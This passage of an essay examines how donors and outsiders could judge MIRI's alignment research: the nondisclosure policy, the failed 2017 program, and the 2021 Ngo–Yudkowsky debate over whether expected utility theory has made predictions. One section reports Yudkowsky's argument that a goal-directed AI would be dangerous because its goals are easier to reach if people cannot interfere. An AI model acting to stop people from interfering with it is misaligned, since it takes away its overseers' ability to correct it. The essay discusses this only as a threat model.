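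The weight of the favorable review depends partly on how many experts Open Philanthropy asked. Suppose a qualified expert has a 20 percent chance of being enthusiastic about logical induction if it is valuable and a 5 percent chance if it is not. If Open Philanthropy had picked one expert in advance, an enthusiastic review would have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the work. If it had asked ten independent experts and exactly one was enthusiastic, the ratio would be about 0.85, which is slight evidence against the work. The expected number of enthusiasts among ten experts is 2 if the work is valuable and 0.5 if it is not, and a single enthusiast fits the second case slightly better.

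Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that the advisors remained doubtful on balance, but it did not say how many people evaluated logical induction. A reader who sees only the enthusiastic review therefore can't tell how surprising it was.

Readers also can't tell exactly what the reviewer was enthusiastic about. Open Philanthropy presented the review as a response to its earlier difficulty in judging MIRI's technical quality. An outstanding machine learning researcher is well placed to judge whether a result is deep and original, and perhaps better placed than a logician to judge whether it could matter for real AI systems. But Open Philanthropy didn't say on the page whether the reviewer expected logical induction to make such systems safer. Someone could admire the theorem and still share all of Dewey's doubts about its use. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money in 2019,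 it still described the basic pros and cons much as before.

The review therefore made MIRI's work more credible to one funder, but it did not make the work easier for others to evaluate. Open Philanthropy could ask the reviewer questions and weigh the answers. Everyone else had to trust Open Philanthropy's choice of expert and its summary of the expert's views, because the 2017 grant page gives the reviewer's qualifications but none of the reviewer's reasons. The paper was much more useful to them, since anyone with the right mathematics could check its proofs, and nostalgebraist could explain why he was unconvinced. Readers of the anonymous 2016 reviews could at least compare the criticisms with Soares's replies.

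## MIRI's unpublished research program, 2018 to 2020

Outsiders could form their own opinions of logical induction because MIRI had published it in full. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. Donors who had found its published papers hard to judge would now be funding work whose results they might never see.

In its announcement, *2018 Update*, MIRI (2018) described a research program it had begun the year before and explained why it would say so little about the work. Several staff members wrote the announcement, but it is in the first person and signed by Soares, MIRI's executive director. He said he was trying to convey his beliefs about secrecy, not to give an argument that would lead any rational person to the same policy.

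### Infinity, Faraday and the idea of deconfusion

Soares wanted readers to judge the program by how much deconfusion it produced, and he explained the idea with a childhood example. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, when subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that 8 equals 0. Soares thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused.

Georg Cantor later proposed that two collections are the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. The whole numbers from 1 up are then as numerous as the whole numbers from 9 up, because 1 pairs with 9, 2 with 10, and so on. If you start with the whole numbers from 1 up and take all of them away, nothing is left, but if you take away only those from 9 up, eight are left. The two removed collections are the same size, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, and the proof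 that 8 equals 0 fails. By age 20, Soares could think clearly about this without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because he had learned the concepts from other people.

He also thinks scientists often have roughly correct intuitions long before they can express them. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and condensed it into a few equations. Soares wrote that MIRI's research at the time was at best like Faraday's journal, and that most scientists could reasonably wait for the equivalent of Maxwell's equations.

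This comparison gives a donor less reassurance than it seems to. Faraday's contemporaries could repeat his experiments and see that a magnet moving through a coil produces a current, even if they didn't understand why. This gave them evidence that his intuition was good well before Maxwell made it precise. We also remember Faraday because he was right, while historians seldom write about people whose intuitions led nowhere. Soares admitted that MIRI had little to match Faraday's experiments. People had to detect its deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

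Soares's best example of deconfusion that outsiders came to recognize was the case for AI risk itself. In 1998, he wrote, even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject made claims that now sound confused, such as that the economy is already superintelligent, or that we could just unplug a dangerous machine. Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could avoid these confusions by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Soares believes that machine learning researchers began to take the risk seriously only after its proponents had sorted out their concepts. Before that, he thinks, good scientists correctly saw that the concepts were incoherent. This concedes a good deal to MIRI's critics, because it means that scientists can be right to ignore ideas that are not yet any good.

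In a footnote, Soares made a claim similar to one Yudkowsky had made to Open Philanthropy in 2016. He complained that AI has no journal or conference where researchers can report becoming a little less confused about something. He thought this was partly because a good clarification usually "sounds obviously true once stated", which makes it hard to present as an impressive result. He apologized for writing papers that did not explain well what had confused him beforehand.

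Researchers could test whether a clarification seems obvious only in hindsight by putting the question to some outsiders before publishing the clarification and recording their answers. If the answers are muddled or contradict one another, and the same people later call the clarification obvious, they learned something from it. If most of them give the right answer immediately, it was obvious all along. The 2016 reviewers read MIRI's answers without first trying the questions, so their reactions can't show whether those answers were already obvious.

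Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said in the same announcement that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". With it, she thought MIRI was working directly on what looked like the critical problem and had a fighting chance. Although she was a sympathetic insider, she could not see the value of the work from its outputs alone.

### The new program and its signs of progress

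Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. This can produce a capable system without revealing how it reasons. MIRI wanted to find a foundation as broadly applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start to be transparent and easier to align. It did not expect to match the speed or efficiency of existing methods, and Soares said its algorithms would not be classifying cat pictures anytime soon. MIRI also wanted to identify parts of thinking that people could fully inspect, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment. Its staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who value mathematical rigor.

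Donors got this outline but no technical details. Soares instead described how the research was developing. Benya Fallenstein had begun a precursor to it about three years earlier, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would work out. Since then, the work had kept leading to new lines of inquiry. "None of us expect this research to die soon," he wrote, and some at MIRI hoped it would eventually lead to ways of attacking all the basic problems of alignment.

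He reported that separate strands of the work had turned out to be connected. The program also seemed to "give out its own guideposts", so new researchers no longer needed almost exactly the same taste in problems as MIRI's existing staff. Good engineers could now contribute, whereas MIRI had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician.

These are mostly reports of how the work felt to the researchers, and Soares described the new lines of inquiry as "exciting-feeling". A failing program can also keep producing new questions, because every obstacle suggests several ways around it. To show that such signs were evidence of progress, MIRI would have had to know how often they appear in research that fails.

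While working on the new program, Soares had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar's tower of logical systems had only partly solved it. Unlike the other signs of progress, a written solution could have been checked by any competent logician, and it would have been good evidence that the unpublished work was producing something. Soares said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". Two years later, MIRI did not mention the solution among the public work it highlighted.

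He did give readers a rule of thumb, which was that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory (MIRI's theory of rational choice) probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. This was candid, but it meant supporters and skeptics would both keep the opinions they already had.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Under the new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected publication to have a specific benefit for safety.

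Soares was worried partly because he couldn't tell whether a successful theory would help only with safety or would also help people build more powerful AI. He compared the harmless case to interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. If the side of a square is between 3.9 and 4.1 meters, its area is between 15.21 and 16.81 square meters. Interval arithmetic shows how large the error can be but doesn't make computers any faster, so its inventors could safely tell everyone. He compared the other case to probability theory, which can't be used alone to recognize a cat but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Since it is very hard to predict what an insight will lead to, Soares favored delays, possibly very long ones.

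He also expected secrecy to speed up the research. He and his colleagues had noticed themselves avoiding ideas because they had not yet worked out whether sharing them would be safe. At retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private, researchers said they thought more freely and their brainstorming went further. These accounts come from people who supported the policy. They were well placed to report how freely they were thinking, but that does not establish that the additional ideas were good.

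Soares also didn't think outsiders lost much when MIRI didn't publish. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction, and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers but deeply misunderstood the reasons for them. MIRI believed it needed to move quickly, and it preferred making progress to explaining half-finished thoughts.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and would do less to help other people working on alignment. Fundraising would also be harder, because prospective donors would have less information for judging the work. MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruiting, but not most of the other drawbacks. It could accept them because money had become less of a constraint. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that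 several people who got rich when cryptocurrency prices rose in 2017 donated to MIRI.

The policy also kept outsiders from finding gaps in proofs, which was what they had done best. A reviewer had found such gaps in 2016, but no outsider could do so when the proof was private. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive islands" for fields that outsiders can't test because of their subject matter. MIRI's mathematics had never been one, but the new policy left outsiders in much the same position.

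The policy also made MIRI's silence nearly uninformative. For example, a group that publishes freely might have a 10 percent chance of going two years without an important public result if its research is going well, and a 60 percent chance if it is going badly. After two silent years, someone who started out 50 percent confident that the research was going well should drop to about 14 percent. If the group keeps most results secret, the two chances might be 80 and 95 percent, and the same silence would lower that confidence only to about 46 percent. This is true whether the group adopted the policy to protect the world or to hide a lack of results.

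### How readers answered

Readers discussed the policy on LessWrong under Rob Bensinger's post *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the announcement. Ben Pace thought secrecy made sense for a group concerned only with research, because important early work often comes from people who have cut themselves off from the opinions of others. But he called it a very bad strategy for building a field. David Manheim had seen the same difficulty in biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack because they might give someone the idea. The user TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had.

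Other readers tried to evaluate the program from its outline. Charlie Steiner pointed out that any system able to classify pictures of cats has to be very complicated. He doubted that replacing neural networks with something else would avoid that complexity, but he could imagine organizing it into reusable parts small enough for a person to think about.

John Maxwell suspected that the word "optimization" was confusing MIRI. In mathematics it means finding the highest or lowest value of a function, but MIRI also used it for what an agent does when it changes its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two meanings had little in common. Soares had written that he could not explain what he meant by "optimization" without taking care to avoid nonsense, so Maxwell was offering the kind of help MIRI said it needed most. MIRI may well have drawn the distinction years earlier,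 but readers of the announcement had no way to find out.

### How donors answered

The pseudonymous donor Larks had compared AI safety charities every year since 2016, judging each mainly by its published research and its budget. He was not a complete outsider, having once been a summer fellow at MIRI and donated to it for years. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, which covers research from 2017, he already found the quality of MIRI's work hard to judge independently because it was abstract and rarely had immediate applications. He nevertheless considered MIRI "basically irreplaceable" if its view of the problem was correct, and described supporting it as a long-shot bet on that view.

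The new policy made Larks stop donating. He accepted that some safety research might have to be secret, and he didn't want researchers to publish dangerous ideas just to please their funders. But he pointed out that a group might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because its members enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. If donors paid anyone who claimed to have important secret results, charlatans would take advantage of them. Major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but he knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. He decided that he could not give to MIRI in good faith in 2018, and he reached the same decision in 2019. MIRI's large budget also counted against it.

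Larks published these decisions in a simple cipher so that readers would reach their own conclusions before seeing his. This was a sensible precaution against donors following him blindly, like the followers of Goldman's guru, but people also wanted to save time. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), a post on the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, told readers who only wanted Larks's favorites to search his review for the word "conclusions".

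MIRI was running a fundraiser when it announced the policy. It had spent $2.1 million in 2017 and expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018. MIRI (2018) reported raising about $4.3 million between January 1 and November 25. By the end of the year, it aimed to raise another $500,000 to reach $4.8 million, its best estimate of its 2019 budget, or $1.2 million to reach $5.5 million, the top of its estimated range. A group of professional poker players offered to match up to $200,000 in donations to MIRI and a partner charity. MIRI reported that its donors "showed up in a big way" on Giving Tuesday, a few days after the announcement.

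Nearly all of the $4.3 million had arrived before most donors could have known about the policy, so the figure is weak evidence of what they thought of it. Later figures are better evidence. Open Philanthropy made another grant in 2019 and, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), provided $4.38 million in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, gave $903,000 that year, and all other contributors together gave about $1.1 million.

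Open Philanthropy's funding equaled about 59 percent of the roughly $7.4 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2020. MIRI's budget had more than tripled in three years, although part of the 2020 spending went to relocating staff during the pandemic. Secrecy may have put off donors like Larks, but MIRI could operate without them because it had one large funder.

MIRI did not say in either update whether any funder had read the unpublished results. A funder could have had good reasons to give without reading them. Open Philanthropy's portfolio argument from 2017, for example, still applied because it rested on MIRI's older papers, staff and history. But other donors could learn nothing about the new program from a grant made for those reasons, however large it was.

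### MIRI gives up the program as its main effort

The first public sign of trouble came a year later, in December 2019, when MIRI wrote that it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results so far. Larks gave this little weight because he thought that organizations' reports on themselves differ mostly because some organizations are more optimistic or eager to sell than others. That is a good reason not to compare a modest organization's reports with a boastful one's, but a weaker reason to ignore a change in one organization's reports. MIRI had sounded much happier in 2018.

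A year later, Soares reported that the program had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI told supporters that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was looking for approaches with better odds. Some of the program's staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue it.

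Soares did not know why the program had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Speed was part of the trouble. MIRI thought it faced a deadline set by the development of AI, so research that might eventually succeed could still be too slow to matter.

The failure did not extend to agent foundations as a whole. MIRI had continued its older research alongside the new program, and in 2020 it singled out two pieces of public work as its most interesting. Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* describes agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns an agent whose hypotheses about its world may all be wrong. However, Soares had said in 2018 that the new program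 was tackling the same sort of problem as the older theory from new angles. The new program's appeal also depended on the same taste in problems, so its failure is some evidence about that taste.

By 2024, MIRI had moved further away from research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it expected to give policy and public communication a higher priority. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. It would continue some technical research, but with less optimism. MIRI repeated that its 2017 program had largely failed, and said that an organization should drop a belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. The reviewers who were unimpressed in 2016 had doubted that the theory would be useful, whereas MIRI's main complaint in 2024 was that there wasn't enough time, so the change doesn't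 vindicate them.

### The insiders as judges of their own program

The people who knew the unpublished research best were excited about it in 2018 but had lost most of their hope by the end of 2020. Soares and Yudkowsky had supplied some of the ideas behind the program, so they had the context that Open Philanthropy's reviewers lacked in 2016. They also had full access to the work, yet they could not tell from its early signs whether it would succeed.

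The program's failure does not prove that starting it was a mistake. Soares had called it "blue sky" research, and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of success usually fails. But he never estimated the program's chance of success, although in 2016 he had given percentages for how reviewers would react to individual papers. In 2018, when he was asking for more trust, he also gave no date by which anyone should expect results. His remark that nobody expected the program to die soon is hard to judge too. MIRI demoted it twenty-five months later, when a few people were still working on it, so his defenders could dispute whether it had died and whether that was soon.

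The case counts against treating a research group's excitement as evidence of progress. New lines of inquiry, unexpected connections and easier hiring all appeared in a program that its leaders soon gave up. One case can't show how often this happens, but anyone who offers the same signs again should explain why they are better evidence this time.

MIRI deserves credit for admitting that the program failed. Nobody outside could have discovered the failure, and Soares could have described two more years of steady progress with little risk of being contradicted. Goldman advises novices to consider an expert's interests, and MIRI's leaders had an obvious interest in describing their work favorably, so their admission is more believable than a favorable report would have been. It also counts against the suspicion that MIRI kept the research secret to hide a lack of results, since a group with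 that motive would have had every reason to keep quiet about the failure.

The admission put less funding at risk than it might have, because MIRI had already received most of its money for the year. In a summary on LessWrong, MIRI (2020) described its funding as good and said it would not hold a winter fundraiser. Still, it could have appealed to donors on the strength of its old plans, and it said it would instead make its case once it had firmer ones.

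Donors can take some comfort from this, but an honest group can still have poor judgment. It will tell its donors when it has lost hope, but by then it has spent their money. Donors who gave in early 2020 could learn about the program's prospects only from people who still believed in it or who had not yet said that they didn't.

After their own research program failed, MIRI's leaders became less certain about the best way to attack the problem and considered supporting a wider range of approaches. But they remained just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives other people had proposed. These views are consistent, because the failure of one approach doesn't make the others better. Still, MIRI had been wrong about the promise of its own research, and it gave outsiders no separate evidence to help them decide how far to trust its low opinion of other people's.

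Secrecy also limited what outsiders could learn from the failure. In 2016, Yudkowsky had counted even the failure of utility indifference as progress, because students could learn from it. By that standard, a failed program can still be useful, but only to people who can see what was tried. MIRI's own researchers could learn from the 2017 program, but outsiders knew only that a group of talented people had looked for an alternative to gradient descent and had mostly stopped. They could not tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the problem or the theory.

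## Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether a deep theory must make predictions, 2021

In late 2021, about a year after MIRI gave up on its unpublished research program, it let outsiders see more of how its leaders reasoned by publishing transcripts of long online conversations about AI risk. In them, researchers who disagreed with Yudkowsky questioned him, and Soares moderated. One of these researchers was Richard Ngo of OpenAI, who took the danger seriously and knew Yudkowsky's writings well, so he had much more context than most of the 2016 reviewers. In the second transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether the theory behind Yudkowsky's fears should already have made some successful predictions.

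### Expected utility theory

The theory was expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It gives each outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its *utility*, for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

A rational agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose catching a flight is worth 100 to a traveler. A taxi has a 95 percent chance of getting her there in time and costs the equivalent of 20, while a bus has a 70 percent chance and costs 2. The taxi scores 95 − 20 = 75 and the bus 70 − 2 = 68, so she should take the taxi.

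The usual argument for the theory is that agents who violate it waste resources. If you would pay a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the apple, you end up with the same apple and three cents less. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to solve hard, unfamiliar problems will have lost most such habits and will steer events toward the outcomes it values, which he calls *consequentialism*. He expects such an AI to be dangerous because almost any goal is easier to reach if people can't interfere. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to these arguments, allows that a machine might still trade in circles when avoiding them is too hard to compute. But people wouldn't notice those circles either, so it might still make sense to treat the machine as coherent.

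The mathematics is less settled than this suggests. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts on LessWrong as EJT, argued in 2023 that the "coherence theorems" safety researchers had been discussing for about fifteen years do not exist. The theorems were supposed to show that anyone who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. Thornley's objection, which anyone can check without first acquiring MIRI's intuitions, concerns agents who can't rank some of their options. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, even if the Paris salary is cut by a dollar. She might swap the Paris job for the Rome job, then swap back at the lower Paris salary, and so lose a dollar. But she can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She then wastes nothing, although no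 utility function represents her preferences.

### Ngo asks for successful predictions

Ngo began with a case in which he thought Yudkowsky had trusted an abstraction too much. Yudkowsky had written extensively about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and so on. Then neural networks became surprisingly capable without it, largely because companies used far more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had not been wrong about recursive self-improvement, but that something more boring had happened first. Ngo pointed out that such an argument relies on the unstated premise that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state such premises out loud.

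Expected utility theory might fail in the same way, by being true of ideal agents but a poor guide to the AI systems people build. Ngo therefore asked what successful predictions anyone had made with it. Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo program. Evolution shaped people to survive on the savanna, yet they went to the moon, and he took this as evidence that planning toward outcomes works far outside the conditions that produced it. Ngo said this wasn't what he had asked for.

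Yudkowsky then said that the theory's deep predictions seldom look new, because people have already made shallow versions of them. The theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy orgasms. Without evolutionary psychology, he argued, there is no reason why organisms shouldn't want to roll down hills instead, even though a skeptic will call the prediction common sense.

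How much these observations support the theory depends on the alternative. They strongly favor it over the view that minds might want anything at all. But Ngo could hold that people plan for some goals and otherwise rely on habits and rules that don't add up to a single utility function. If so, people would still almost certainly want some things more than others and dodge regulations. The likelihood ratio between this view and Yudkowsky's is therefore about 1, and more observations of the same kind won't change that.

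Ngo also worried about hindsight. People with a beautiful theory that fits the data tend to overestimate how much the data favor it, and he thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky objected that there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that people had already seen what both can do. Ngo thought this made it stranger that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either.

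Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction. He said that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to divide limited resources among competing plans by roughly multiplying how much it values each outcome by how likely it thinks that outcome is. Observations could count against this prediction, as Popper required. But nobody could check it in 2021, and Ngo had asked for predictions that had already succeeded.

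Yudkowsky suspected a double standard and asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from a well-known essay by Paul Christiano, which argued that AI would transform the economy gradually. The complaint is fair, but if neither theory has passed such a test, we should be less confident in both. Yudkowsky also gave credit for advance predictions himself. In a later conversation with Ngo, he counted the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's advisors in 2016, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about it. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached human-level generality. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any such predictions and said that on his view of the future he wasn't supposed to know such things.

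Yudkowsky said he had already adjusted his confidence for the lack of detailed predictions. If he were lost in a forest, he would guess which way was north and walk, but he wouldn't trust the guess as much as a map. That is sensible for someone who has to act, but it is harder to reconcile with his forecast. When Ngo asked how likely humanity was to be saved by what Yudkowsky called a "miracle", he put the chance below 10 percent, though largely because he thought people were too unprepared to take advantage of one.

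### Experience that others lack

Yudkowsky also explained Ngo's doubts by saying that the typical person in effective altruism had never discovered an unexpected order in things, or used a simple idea that correctly covers cases nobody had in mind. To such people, he said, "this is consequentialism" sounds like blaming capitalism for everything wrong with the world. He alluded to the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students who could recite that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarized, but didn't realize that this applied to the water outside the window. As a remedy, Yudkowsky suggested taking a few dozen agents whose choices supposedly violate expected utility theory and working out how to extract money from each. But he said it "feels doomed" to try to convey the real source of his knowledge.

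This is another appeal to inferential distance, this time about a way of thinking instead of a result. Someone who did the exercise would learn to recognize waste in an agent's choices, but the exercise wouldn't show them that future AI systems will have little of it.

Ngo explained his view more clearly in the comments under the transcript. He thought it was hard even to produce a theory definite enough to be wrong. He said most attempts to unify many different phenomena are too vague or incoherent for that, and work more like metaphors. He wouldn't know how to begin explaining how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, for example, because nobody has said precisely what follows from money flowing or markets being turbulent. He thought expected utility was well defined in a few artificial settings, and that people extended it to everything else by intuition. He admitted that the comparison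 with fluid dynamics exaggerated his view, since he considered consequentialism an important idea. He wanted advance predictions because, like bets, they help show whether people have a definite claim in mind.

Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was treating two kinds of idea alike. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers could use it to find Neptune. Probability theory and calculus are tools for reasoning. Yudkowsky thought it would have been a mistake to ask Newton for some impressive object that calculus had produced before letting him apply it to the planets. He thought the right question was how we know that the mathematics approximately describes planets, or AI systems.

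Ngo accepted this for calculus, because everyone can see exactly how it applies to a moving planet. But Yudkowsky had the full idea of consequentialism in his head and Ngo did not, so when Yudkowsky told him that something followed from it, Ngo was in much the same position as someone hearing the investor George Soros say that something follows from his theory of markets. Someone defended trusting strong intuitions if you have a good record and it is obvious to you that you aren't a crackpot. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but asked what observers should believe if they don't have time to acquire those intuitions themselves.

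Goldman's novice has the same problem. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't solve it, because people who have grown attached to a metaphor would also feel they can see what others miss.

### Mentors, peer review and tests

In the later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how close language models were to doing science. Yudkowsky said that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages. He believed that China had paid for universities, journals and doctorates but had few such lineages, so the money produced papers but little science. On this view, universities can give credentials to people who can't do real science, and outsiders who rely on credentials will pick the wrong experts.

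Skills are often passed on this way, and a written account may leave out much of what an apprentice learns. But unless other people can confirm a lineage's discoveries, it may pass on its founder's mistakes as faithfully as the skills, as in Nguyen's runaway echo chambers.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, urged Yudkowsky to write down how theories of this kind become credible. Yudkowsky had said that this would take a series of essays he had no time to write. Ngo didn't expect the essays to help much. He preferred that Yudkowsky keep correcting specific mistakes in other people's proposals until people had seen enough examples to generalize. Researchers could partly test this approach. If people learned from these corrections to predict which new proposals Yudkowsky would reject, and why, that would show that he has a consistent skill he can teach. Researchers would still have to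 find out whether the proposals he rejects really fail.

Yudkowsky's low opinion of ordinary science also made it harder to settle his disagreement with Ngo. They tried to design an experiment in which GPT-3 would compete with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Ngo suggested giving the person an economics textbook for a month and then asking both of them simple questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, so a fair contest would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practice writing similar ones. He also thought the result would be little evidence of scientific talent, since a program can rearrange economists' sentences without being able to discover anything.

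Ngo then observed that a narrow AI could write well-reviewed scientific papers without contradicting Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky didn't trust the reviewers. Yudkowsky agreed that this might already have happened, and found an article about three MIT students who had fooled scientific journals. Ngo called the position reasonable, but said it made it harder to find tests whose results they would predict differently. Peer review is a poor measure of discovery in many fields, but someone who rejects it should name another measure in advance so that observers have an agreed way to find out if he was wrong.

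### A theory too dangerous to state

Yudkowsky also didn't want to disclose some of his evidence because it involved his specific ideas about how to reach human-level AI. Open Philanthropy had recently published estimates of how much computation it would take to train such an AI, based partly on comparisons with the brain. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who learned specifically how the AI would work would stop trusting the comparison. He pointed out that because we know in detail how bodies and computers use energy, we can see that the energy use of one is a poor guide to that of the other.

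Ngo replied that his experience had been the opposite. Human abilities had grown very quickly by evolutionary standards, and he had once found this a fairly compelling reason to expect AI to advance suddenly. After studying the human case, he attributed part of this growth to a sharp cultural shift that would not recur when people train AI, so the details had moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. Soares asked Yudkowsky, in effect, to clarify his claim or withdraw it. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to make the general argument for exactly the case Ngo cared about. He was looking for a way around a dilemma: stating a true theory of AI capabilities would harm the world by helping people build dangerous systems, while relying on a false one would make his argument unsound.

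MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy out of the same fear, but that policy covered research results. In this debate the secret was a premise in a public argument, and readers can't give much weight to a premise they aren't allowed to see.

People can keep a theory secret and still publish some of its predictions, just as an investment firm can show its returns without explaining its methods. If even the prediction is dangerous, its author can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can practically recover a long enough text from its hash, but once the author releases the text, anyone can confirm that it produces the same code. This works only for predictions that will eventually prove true or false, and an author who publishes many hashes could reveal only the correct predictions. Yudkowsky could still have used hashes to build a track record without telling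 anyone how to build an AI.

Both men made some public forecasts. Ngo predicted that AI could master mathematics, like the game of Go, without deep general intelligence. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. AI systems have since become very good at mathematics, but this barely favors either man's view over the other's, because both expected mathematics to be easier than science. Yudkowsky was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable and correct science papers, and largely confident that GPT-5 would not either. He could not absolutely rule out that very large amounts of shallow thinking would produce such papers within five years.

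Yudkowsky also said he expected AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialized self-driving cars. In a comment on November 14 he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with wording such as "would not be the least bit surprised if." Companies now sell rides in driverless cars in several cities, so the original forecast has failed on any ordinary reading. The quoted wording can't fail in that way, because events that wouldn't surprise us often don't happen. Yudkowsky was right to correct a statement that was stronger than his belief, but an observer can learn less from the corrected version.

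### Wentworth's prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who shared much of Yudkowsky's view, gave Ngo the kind of prediction he had asked for. *Embedded Agency*, an earlier LessWrong post, proposed that a complete physical description of a bacterium should let us work out what it in effect believes and wants. But you can make almost any behavior look rational if you can choose any wants you like. In the comments under the transcript, Wentworth avoided this problem by looking only at a cell's resources.

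Cells make and use up many substances, including ATP, which carries energy to most of their reactions. Wentworth predicted that at any given time we can assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He said he had seen no data on this and offered it as an advance prediction.

Suppose a cell can turn substance A into substance B by spending one ATP, and can also turn B back into A without recovering the ATP. Write v(A) for the value of A, and let v(ATP) be what a charged ATP molecule is worth beyond its spent form. If both reactions run at once, neither can lose value, so

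v(A) + v(ATP) ≤ v(B)

v(B) ≤ v(A)

Together these give v(A) + v(ATP) ≤ v(A), so v(ATP) ≤ 0. ATP would have zero or negative value to the cell, even though making it takes the cell a lot of work. The food the cell makes ATP from would be worthless too, because turning valuable food into worthless ATP would lose value. The prediction is therefore that a cell won't run both reactions at once.

If ATP did not have to be worth something, every substance could have a value of zero, so the inequalities would hold in any cell and the prediction would rule nothing out. Given this condition, Farkas's lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, implies that suitable values exist exactly when no combination of the active reactions forms a loop whose only net effect is to burn ATP. The general claim about values therefore amounts to the claim that cells avoid such loops, however many steps the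 loops have.

This uses utilities but no probabilities. Wentworth also sketched an extension to reserves like fat, whose value should be an average over possible future environments. For example, suppose a gram of fat is worth 1 in times of plenty and 9 in a famine, while a gram of stored sugar is worth 2 in times of plenty and 4 in a famine. If the organism behaves as though a famine has a 25 percent chance, fat is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3 and sugar is worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. The same 25 percent has to fit every other reserve, so if the organism's fat implied one probability and its sugar another, that would be evidence against the theory.

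### Cells that seem to waste energy

Biologists have long known about loops of this kind, called substrate cycles or *futile cycles*. In the textbook example, one enzyme uses an ATP to attach a second phosphate group to a sugar called fructose 6-phosphate, and another enzyme removes it. If both work at once, the cell ends up with the same sugar and one less ATP. Many organisms, including the bacterium *E. coli*, have both enzymes because they need one to break sugar down and the other to make it. Cells usually suppress one enzyme when the other is active, as Wentworth would expect, but not always completely.

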